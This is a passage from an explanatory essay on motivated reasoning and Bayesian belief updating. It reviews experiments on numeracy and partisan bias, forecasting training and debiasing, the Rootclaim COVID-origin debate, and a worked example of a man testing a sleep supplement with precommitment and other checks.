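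In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues asked British participants to read a table about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism in German towns. Participants' bias towards conclusions that fit their ideology fell only slightly when the researchers added a paragraph explaining how to calculate the percentages, perhaps because many people skipped it. The bias fell substantially in a second experiment, where the table itself included the percentages.

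The first of these experiments found no motivated numeracy either. But highly numerate participants read the skin-cream table correctly 89% of the time and the prayer-room table only 68%, while less numerate participants did about equally badly on both. A political topic may therefore make skilled people less careful without making them favour their own side more than less skilled people do.

Studies of other topics and countries don't show that skill increases bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 Germans to judge whether claims about climate and crime were true. They measured bias by comparing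 each person's accuracy on claims where the correct answer suited the left with their accuracy where it suited the right. This bias had almost no correlation with education (0.01) and only a weak one with political knowledge (0.15), which accounted for about 2% of the variation in bias.

### Comparing beliefs with Bayes' rule

These experiments asked people to read a table or judge a claim, but didn't measure whether they updated their beliefs correctly. Tappin and colleagues measured this in two experiments, with about 500 and 1,000 Americans. Participants rated how likely 16 political statements from fact-checking websites were to be true, such as the claim that average wages had risen during Barack Obama's last four years in office. Half the statements would have helped Democrats if true, and half would have helped Republicans.

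After giving each credence, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the first experiment, they knew that this signal was right two thirds of the time, so it had a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone at 60% who saw "TRUE" should have moved to 75%. After all 16 statements, participants saw each one again and gave their new credence.

Participants also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents.

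People who did better on the test tended to have credences closer to the answers Bayes' rule gave. Between two participants with different test scores, the higher scorer was closer about 60% of the time. Comparing credences by their ratio instead of their difference lowered that figure to about 53%, and in the first experiment that result could have been due to chance.

High scorers' advantage disappeared when Tappin and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the signals hidden. High scorers must therefore have made better use of the signals, rather than simply giving steadier answers when asked the same question twice. They may also have remembered the signals better, since nobody saw them again before giving their final answers.

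In the second experiment, participants knew only that the signals were right more often than not. Each person estimated how reliable the signals were, and Tappin and colleagues used that estimate to calculate what the person should have concluded. Most people updated too little by this standard, but high scorers again came closer to it.

Compared with low scorers, high scorers responded more to welcome signals than to unwelcome ones, which looked like greater bias. In the first experiment, this was mostly because low scorers moved too far towards unwelcome signals and not far enough towards welcome ones. High scorers were closer to the correct answer in both cases. The low scorers' errors probably didn't reflect bias against their own party. Most people began by believing statements that suited their party, so careless answers the second time would tend to favour it less than their first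 answers did.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what researchers measure, since people can give evidence a low rating and still be persuaded by it. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking coffee to a disease in women. They rated the research more negatively than other people did, but still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

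Cognitive reflection can also have different effects on how people rate evidence and on what they end up believing. In 2013 Kahan had people take the Cognitive Reflection Test and told some that believers in climate change tended to do better on it, and others that sceptics did. Liberals thought the test more valid in the first case and conservatives in the second, and the highest scorers disagreed most. Tappin and colleagues say they replicated this pattern when they asked people to rate the accuracy of individual signals, even though high scorers' final beliefs were closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes.

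Such ratings don't necessarily show a political motive, because it can be reasonable to trust a source less when it contradicts what you believe, as it was for Helen with her surveyor. Skilled people might also be better at noticing such contradictions. Tappin and colleagues avoid this problem by making the correct answer depend on each person's prior.

However, Tappin and colleagues used one-word signals such as "TRUE", which people can't search for mistakes as Maya can search a table. If skilled people become biased by searching for flaws in unwelcome studies, the experiment would not have detected this. Tappin and colleagues also chose statements that favoured one party but weren't about long-standing disputes such as gun control. And seeing 16 similar problems in a row may have helped high scorers notice that they should treat every problem the same way.

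Even so, the large replication by Stagnaro and colleagues, which used difficult tables and divisive topics, found that numeracy helped equally on both sides. There is now fairly strong evidence that skilled people don't generally read numbers in a more partisan way than others do. This evidence doesn't show that they are free of bias, and it doesn't show how they choose what to read or which arguments to check.

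### What training does

People who reason well may differ from others in many ways, so it helps to look at experiments that teach the skill to people chosen at random. The largest tests come from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers that entered a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that training in probability made volunteers' forecasts of world events more accurate. The training taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It improved both their calibration and their ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

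In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported results from four years of these tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training, so a forecaster who would have scored 0.20 would score about 0.18 or 0.19. That is a worthwhile improvement for an hour's work, but Augenblick and Rabin found that even these forecasters moved their credences too much on average.

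The implications for motivated reasoning are less clear, because the training combined several lessons, and a forecaster could improve by using base rates without becoming more willing to accept unwelcome news. Most forecasters probably also had little personal stake in the answers.

Other researchers have tried to reduce biases directly. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and a video that taught people about errors such as confirmation bias. Both reduced the errors for at least two months. The game, which gave people practice and feedback on their own mistakes, generally worked better. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues gave similar training to graduate students, who also solved a business case without knowing it was part of the research. Those who were trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis.

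These results suggest that training can carry over to problems that don't mention bias. But an invented business case doesn't require people to give up a belief they have defended for years, and the students had no particular reason to want one solution to be right.

People also have to realise that they need to use what they have learned. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that the blind spot was no smaller among people with greater cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting that you may be biased isn't enough. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with a larger blind spot benefited less from training to reduce another bias.

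### Questions that get scored and questions that don't

Suppose Lena is one of the best forecasters on a website that scores its users' predictions. When she gives a ceasefire an 80% chance and the fighting continues, her score gets worse and she looks for what she missed. She is just as confident that her sister moved abroad to avoid looking after their parents. Her sister denies it, no website will score the belief, and Lena would have to apologise if it were false.

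Lena's record shows that she can reason well about probabilities, but not that she does so about her sister. On the website, her mistakes have consequences for her and she finds out about them. At home, changing her mind might hurt her more than being wrong. Kahan's research group relies on the same imbalance to argue that motivated reasoning about the climate can be rational for the individual.

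Paying people for accuracy doesn't always remove motivated reasoning. Thaler's participants could win money for accuracy but still favoured messages that suited their party. Forecasting tournaments also provide repeated feedback, and people volunteer for them because they want to be accurate. People who learn to be careful under those conditions may or may not be careful without them.

Few studies have directly examined people who habitually use Bayes' rule in daily life. The closest evidence concerns "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project. In 2017, Mellers and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether superforecasters' judgments were consistent and obeyed the rules of probability. The superforecasters did as well as or better than other forecasters and students. Good forecasting therefore goes along with coherent reasoning more generally, but participants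 in these tests didn't have to accept anything they would rather not believe.

### The Rootclaim debate

A public debate about the origin of COVID-19 gives a rare view of people applying Bayes' rule to a question they cared about. Rootclaim, an organisation founded by Saar Wilf that publishes Bayesian calculations about disputed events, had concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan. It offered to bet $100,000 on a debate about this conclusion. Peter Miller accepted and argued that the virus had spread to people from animals at the city's Huanan market. In early 2024, both judges ruled that Miller's explanation was more likely.

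The writer Scott Alexander compared six calculations of the odds, including his own and those of the two debaters and two judges. The most extreme estimates differed by 23 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²³. Alexander didn't take Miller's figure entirely seriously, but without it the range was still about seven orders of magnitude. Even the non-debaters' estimates differed by a factor of about 50, which is the difference between odds of 1 to 1 (50%) and 50 to 1 (98%).

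Gaps like these can arise without any arithmetical mistake. Suppose two people disagree by a factor of five about each of ten likelihood ratios, always in the same direction. Multiplying the ratios together compounds these modest disagreements into a factor of nearly ten million.

Much of the gap came from how they interpreted the first known cluster of cases, which was at the market. Miller thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a virus from a laboratory to appear first at one of the few places in the city that sold live wild animals. Wilf replied that a busy market is a likely place for people to notice an outbreak that began elsewhere. Wilf also considered the furin cleavage site, an unusual feature of the virus, much stronger evidence of laboratory work than Miller did.

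Wilf also objected to extreme likelihood ratios in general, because any model might be wrong. Suppose someone thinks that a cluster at the market was certain if the virus came from there and had a 1 in 10,000 chance if it came from a laboratory, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If they then allow a 1% chance that they have misunderstood how outbreaks come to light and that the cluster was certain either way, the ratio falls to about 100. But anyone who makes this allowance should make it for evidence on both sides.

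The size of the disagreement doesn't show motivated reasoning, because people can honestly disagree about questions this difficult. Still, both debaters had money at stake and a side to defend, and the experiments on arguing suggest that this can affect how people take in evidence. Rootclaim rejected the verdict, arguing that the judges had handled the probabilities badly, and continued to think that a laboratory was the more likely source.

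## Checks to run on one's own updating

Rootclaim and Miller had two judges to tell them when an argument was weak. Someone who updates in private has to judge their own arguments, with the same wishes that may have distorted their belief. This is easier before the evidence arrives, when they don't yet know which numbers they will want to change.

Felix has bought a supplement that is supposed to improve sleep. He is 50% confident that it works, and he hopes it does, because he has recommended it to friends and paid for a six-month supply. He plans to take it for a week and count his good nights. He puts the probability of at least five good nights at 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Five or more would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise his credence to 67%. Fewer than five would have a ratio of 0.4/0.7 and lower it to 36%.

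He can protect each input with a different check:

| Check | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the prior and both likelihoods before looking | The prior and the model | You must commit yourself to rough numbers |
| Ask what the opposite result would have done | The reading and weight of the evidence | It can pull you towards the middle |
| Judge a method or source before learning its verdict | Trust in the source | Somebody may have to hide the verdict from you |
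| Ask how the evidence was selected | The choice of what to look at | The answer may be hard to find |
| Fix the stopping point | The amount of evidence | You may stop when more evidence would be useful |
| Charge every new excuse against the belief | The model, once the result is in | You must estimate how likely the excuse was beforehand |
| Keep a dated log of credences | Your memory of the other inputs | It takes many questions to reveal a pattern |

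### Before the first night

Felix writes down the date, his prior and his two likelihoods. He adds that he will stop after seven nights, and that a good night means falling asleep within half an hour and waking no more than once. He will record each night the next morning. If he waited until Sunday, he could see that he was one good night short and decide to count Wednesday as good.

The selection check affects the 0.3, the probability of five good nights without a working supplement. Felix bought the supplement after an unusually bad fortnight, and his sleep would probably have improved afterwards anyway. If he took that fortnight as his normal sleep, he might set the probability at only 0.15, and five good nights would then raise his belief that the supplement works to 80% instead of 67%. So he bases the figure on his last three months of sleep. He should also ask how the seller chose the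 glowing reviews on its website, since they may be part of why he started at 50%.

Precommitment means fixing a prediction or a standard before seeing the result. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested it with a difficult anagram task. Some participants predicted how well they would do, while others reported only afterwards what they would have predicted. Those who predicted in advance were further from their actual performance, and they also changed their opinion of their verbal ability more. Further studies suggested that they did so because they had a larger gap between prediction and performance to explain, rather than because people misremembered their initial ratings of their ability.

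People can also overreact, so changing your mind more isn't always an improvement. But the result fits Fischhoff and Beyth's research on hindsight. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call precommitment widely effective, but several of their examples concern sticking to a plan, such as students who did better after committing to evenly spaced deadlines. Those examples are weaker evidence that precommitment helps people form accurate beliefs.

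### Four good nights

Felix has had four good nights. According to his sheet, he should now be at 36%, but he can think of several reasons not to be.

He might lower the threshold. Four out of seven is more than half, and he now feels that this is what he really meant by sleeping well. If he counts four good nights as a success and still moves to 67%, he has made the test easier to pass without reducing how much a pass counts. Suppose each night is good with probability 0.68 if the supplement works and 0.54 if it doesn't, independently of the other nights. These figures give almost exactly his 0.6 and 0.3 for five or more good nights. The probabilities of four or more are 0.85 and 0.59, so passing the easier test should take him only to 59%. If he would move to 67% after any week with four or more good nights, his average posterior is 58%, when it should be 50%.

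This move can be made honestly. Four is a near miss, but "fewer than five" treats it the same as none. By the night-by-night figures, exactly four good nights has a likelihood ratio of 0.85, which would put him at 46%. He can use this finer calculation if he would also have used it after exactly five good nights, when it would have given him 61% instead of 67%. Writing down a likelihood for every possible count would have been better, but it takes more work. On either calculation, he is less confident than he was before the week.

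Felix might carry on for another night. If the eighth night is good, he will have his five good nights, but the 67% on his sheet won't apply, because it was calculated for five in seven. By the same night-by-night figures, five in eight should leave him at 52%. The evidence for this check is mathematical. As Nadia's search showed, stopping when you like the answer does no harm if you count everything correctly, but Felix would be using a likelihood ratio from a different experiment. If he wants another chance, he can run a second full week and keep the first one in the calculation. Five good nights in that week would take him from 36% to 53%, and he could reach 67% only by leaving out the first week.

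He might decide that it was a bad week, because he had a deadline at work and it was hot. Suppose that one week in five is so disrupted that he has only a 0.1 chance of five good nights, whether or not the supplement works. His original 0.6 and 0.3 were for any week, so they already included disrupted weeks. After the poor result, the probability that this was a disrupted week should rise from 20% to 33%, but his credence in the supplement should still be 36%, because raising it would mean counting disrupted weeks twice.

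If he knows the week was disrupted because the neighbours were drilling every night, the result isn't evidence either way and he can stay at 50%. But then he must also be willing to discard five good nights from such a week. The simplest safeguard is to list beforehand what would make a week invalid, and to check the list before adding up the nights. If he explains a poor result with an excuse he hadn't allowed for, he must lower his confidence, as the villager had to with the broken taboo, and the less likely the excuse was beforehand, the more he must lower it.

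Finally, he might remember starting out more confident. By Marta's backward calculation, he would have to have started at 64% to be at 50% now. That is a modest change, and he may sincerely believe it, but the starting figure on his sheet is 50%. He can rewrite the sheet, so an email to a friend would protect him better and take no more effort.

### Considering the opposite

Felix could also ask whether he would have mentioned the heat or the deadline if he had slept well on six nights. If not, he is using them only because he dislikes the result.

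In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this kind of question in two experiments with a total of 150 people. One examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. For evidence on social issues, the instruction was to ask whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

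The difference is plausible because someone who already feels fair sees nothing to change when told to be fair. The question about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make.

Later tests have mostly supported the method for errors in which people have little stake. Axt and To describe experiments in which people became less overconfident about trivia answers after listing reasons those answers might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard, and found that it affected experts less after they listed arguments against the number. The effects can be small and uneven. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they didn't.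 Their ratings of its service hardly differed.

The results are less encouraging where people have beliefs to defend. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. It compared three methods, which were considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and appealing to social norms. Participants given none of these preferred information that agreed with them and rated it more favourably. Only the appeal to social norms made people less selective about what they read, and none of the methods significantly reduced the bias in their ratings. The question is still worth asking because it takes little effort and sometimes exposes a double standard, but Felix shouldn't assume that asking it has made him impartial.

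Sometimes another possibility is more useful to consider than the opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative outcome would also help. But according to Axt and To, a later experiment on this approach found no benefit when people thought the alternative implausible. If Felix had slept well, the most useful alternative might have been that he had also given up coffee in the evenings.

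### Judging a study before knowing its result

Felix then finds a published trial of the supplement. He asks a friend to cover the results, reads the methods, and notes that the trial had only forty participants, who reported their own sleep. He decides that such a trial would find a benefit with probability 0.7 if the supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't. Finding a benefit would raise his probability that the supplement works from 36% to 67%, and finding none would lower it to 18%.

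The trial found no benefit. Felix now feels that forty people is a very small sample. It is, but he knew that when he chose 0.7 and 0.2, so his doubts about the trial are already in the calculation. If he discounts the result again, he counts those doubts twice, the same mistake Helen made with her surveyor.

The best evidence for judging a study's methods before seeing its results comes from four experiments with 4,010 people, reported in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) and later in *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024). Participants rated the methods of politically relevant studies either before or after learning the results. In every experiment, political beliefs influenced the ratings of people who knew the results more than those of people with similar views who didn't. People who knew the results marked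 down unwelcome studies more than they marked up welcome ones. Rating the methods first also affected how credible people later found unwelcome findings and how they changed their beliefs in response.

Celniker takes this as evidence against the view that partisans only try to be accurate. That may not follow, because perfect Bayesians could show the same pattern. The explanation matters less for Felix. If he sets his trust before he knows the verdict, applying Bayes' rule afterwards will lower it by the correct amount, so he doesn't need to lower it himself.

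In Ebersole's last study, participants evaluated research comparing home care with day care for children. Some had to say which of two scientific methods they thought more valid before they knew what each had found. These participants didn't rate the research according to their initial beliefs, and they also updated more. Without this commitment, participants' ratings followed what they believed about childcare, not what they hoped was true. The study therefore supports precommitment as a remedy for confirmation bias, but doesn't show how well it works against wishful thinking.

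Blind judgement is often impractical because headlines usually give the result first, and people tend to know what a campaigning organisation will say before they open its report. Felix can still write down how much he trusts a source before he reads its next report, or ask a friend to describe a study's methods without the findings.

### Where the checks fail

Felix could complete his sheet because he still had a week of evidence to come. Ana had already read her friend's polite reply when she began to wonder what it meant. She can still ask how she would have interpreted silence, but she has to imagine the answer, and she now knows which one would suit her. A log won't help her much either, since the statistical tests need many questions and she has one. Many beliefs about family, work and one's own past are hard to check for the same reasons.

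Felix's likelihoods are also guesses. He could have defended any figure from 0.2 to 0.45 for the chance of five good nights without a working supplement. After his poor week, those figures would put his credence anywhere from 33% to 42%. The uncertainty doesn't matter much here, because every figure in that range makes him less confident. If some had raised his credence and others had lowered it, he should have concluded that the week told him little. He needs to choose the range before he sees the result, for the same reason he needs to choose the numbers in advance.

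A person can reduce the error in a guess by imagining what someone who disagrees would guess, then averaging the two. Axt and To describe experiments in which people did this for quantities such as the weight of a grand piano. Their averages were more accurate when the imagined person disagreed with them than when the imagined person agreed.

None of the checks would reveal that Felix's starting 50% was wishful. Suppose someone with the same information and no supply to use up would have started at 20%. The poor week should then have left Felix at 12.5%, not 36%. His sheet, his stopping point and his arithmetic would all still be in order. As Little and Nunnari pointed out, even a researcher could hardly detect the problem from his updating. The best he can do is look for a comparison that doesn't involve the wish. He could count how many of the last ten sleep remedies he tried are still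 in use, or ask what he would say about this one if a colleague he disliked were selling it.

The checks can also become another way to protect a belief. Maya examined only the studies she disliked, and Felix could check his reasoning only when the result disappoints him. He also can't rely on feeling biased as a sign that he needs to check. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European government, along with a group of master's students. Both groups had a bias blind spot, and its size had no detectable correlation with how much confirmation bias people actually showed. About 40 minutes of training reduced confirmation bias in both groups but didn't remove it, and without an untrained group, it's unclear how much of the improvement came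 from taking the test twice. It is safer to decide in advance which kinds of question get the full procedure, such as those where a wrong answer would cost more than a certain sum.

### What a critic or a bet adds

Felix shows the sheet to his sister Nora before the first night. She asks whether he is changing anything else that week, and he remembers that he plans to stop drinking coffee. That gives him another reason to expect good nights even if the supplement does nothing, so he either raises the 0.3 he assigned to good nights in that case or keeps drinking coffee until the test is over.

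The accountability experiments in Kunda's review suggest that a critic is most useful before the result is known. Axt and To describe an experiment in which groups chose someone to work in a home for young offenders. Groups that expected to have to explain their decision in a letter considered more of the candidates' attributes and did so more consistently. Critics can be biased too. If Nora thinks all supplements are a fraud, she will find faults only in results that favor the supplement. Felix can limit this by asking her to write down her own likelihoods before the week begins.

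Considering the opposite may also be easier in a group. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* cites earlier work in which a prompt to think in opposites helped small groups but not individuals. The paper itself found that training helped people who worked alone, though on a different task, Wason's number-triplet problem.

Nora can run a blind test for Felix, which he can't do by himself. She can fill identical capsules with either the supplement or flour, give him some weeks of each, and keep a record. Felix would record his nights without knowing which capsules he was taking, so his hopes couldn't affect what he counts as a good night. This takes months, which is a lot of trouble for a cheap supplement but might be worth it for an expensive treatment.

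A bet forces people to state terms. If Felix says he is still at 50%, Nora can ask what he would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if he has at least five good nights next week. The ticket is worth $45 to him at 50% and $41 at 36%. These values are close because a bet can reveal little about a belief when its outcome depends only loosely on that belief. Felix also decides which nights were good, so they would need a sleep tracker or some other judge.

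According to Axt and To, there is only weak evidence that financial incentives reduce bias, especially where people don't know how to do better. A bet may therefore help Felix more through its other effects. He and Nora must agree beforehand on what would count as success, neither can change the terms alone, and she has a reason to tell him what he has overlooked.

### Overcorrecting towards 50%

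These checks can also make people doubt beliefs that they have good reason to hold. Axt and To discuss two possible explanations for why considering the opposite works. People may choose an answer midway between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and give a moderate answer to express this. Either habit would help someone who was overconfident but harm someone who wasn't.

Suppose Felix is 95% sure that coffee keeps him awake, and 95% of the beliefs he holds this firmly are true. He spends ten minutes imagining that coffee has no effect on him and lowers his credence to 75%. He has learned nothing about coffee, because the ease with which he can imagine being wrong isn't evidence that he is. If he does this with all such beliefs, his average Brier score on them rises from 0.048 to 0.088, which is almost twice as bad. Considering the opposite should change his credence only if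 he finds something new, such as a fact he had ignored, an explanation he hadn't thought of or a mistake in his arithmetic.

Moving towards 50% isn't neutral. After his poor week, Felix should be at 36%. If he settles on 43% to be balanced, he has moved towards what he hoped for.

People who know they want a particular answer may overcorrect for it. In some experiments on first impressions, researchers made a trait come easily to participants' minds. Participants who were then reminded of this shifted their judgment of another person away from the trait, while those who weren't reminded shifted towards it. Felix might similarly distrust any good news about the supplement because he wants it to work. Suppose he would have stayed at 50% after five good nights, instead of rising to the 67% that followed from his sheet, but would still have fallen to 36% after fewer. His average posterior would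 be 42.5%, so he could have expected to lose confidence before taking any capsules. He would be violating conservation of expected evidence, as Ana did, but against his own hopes.
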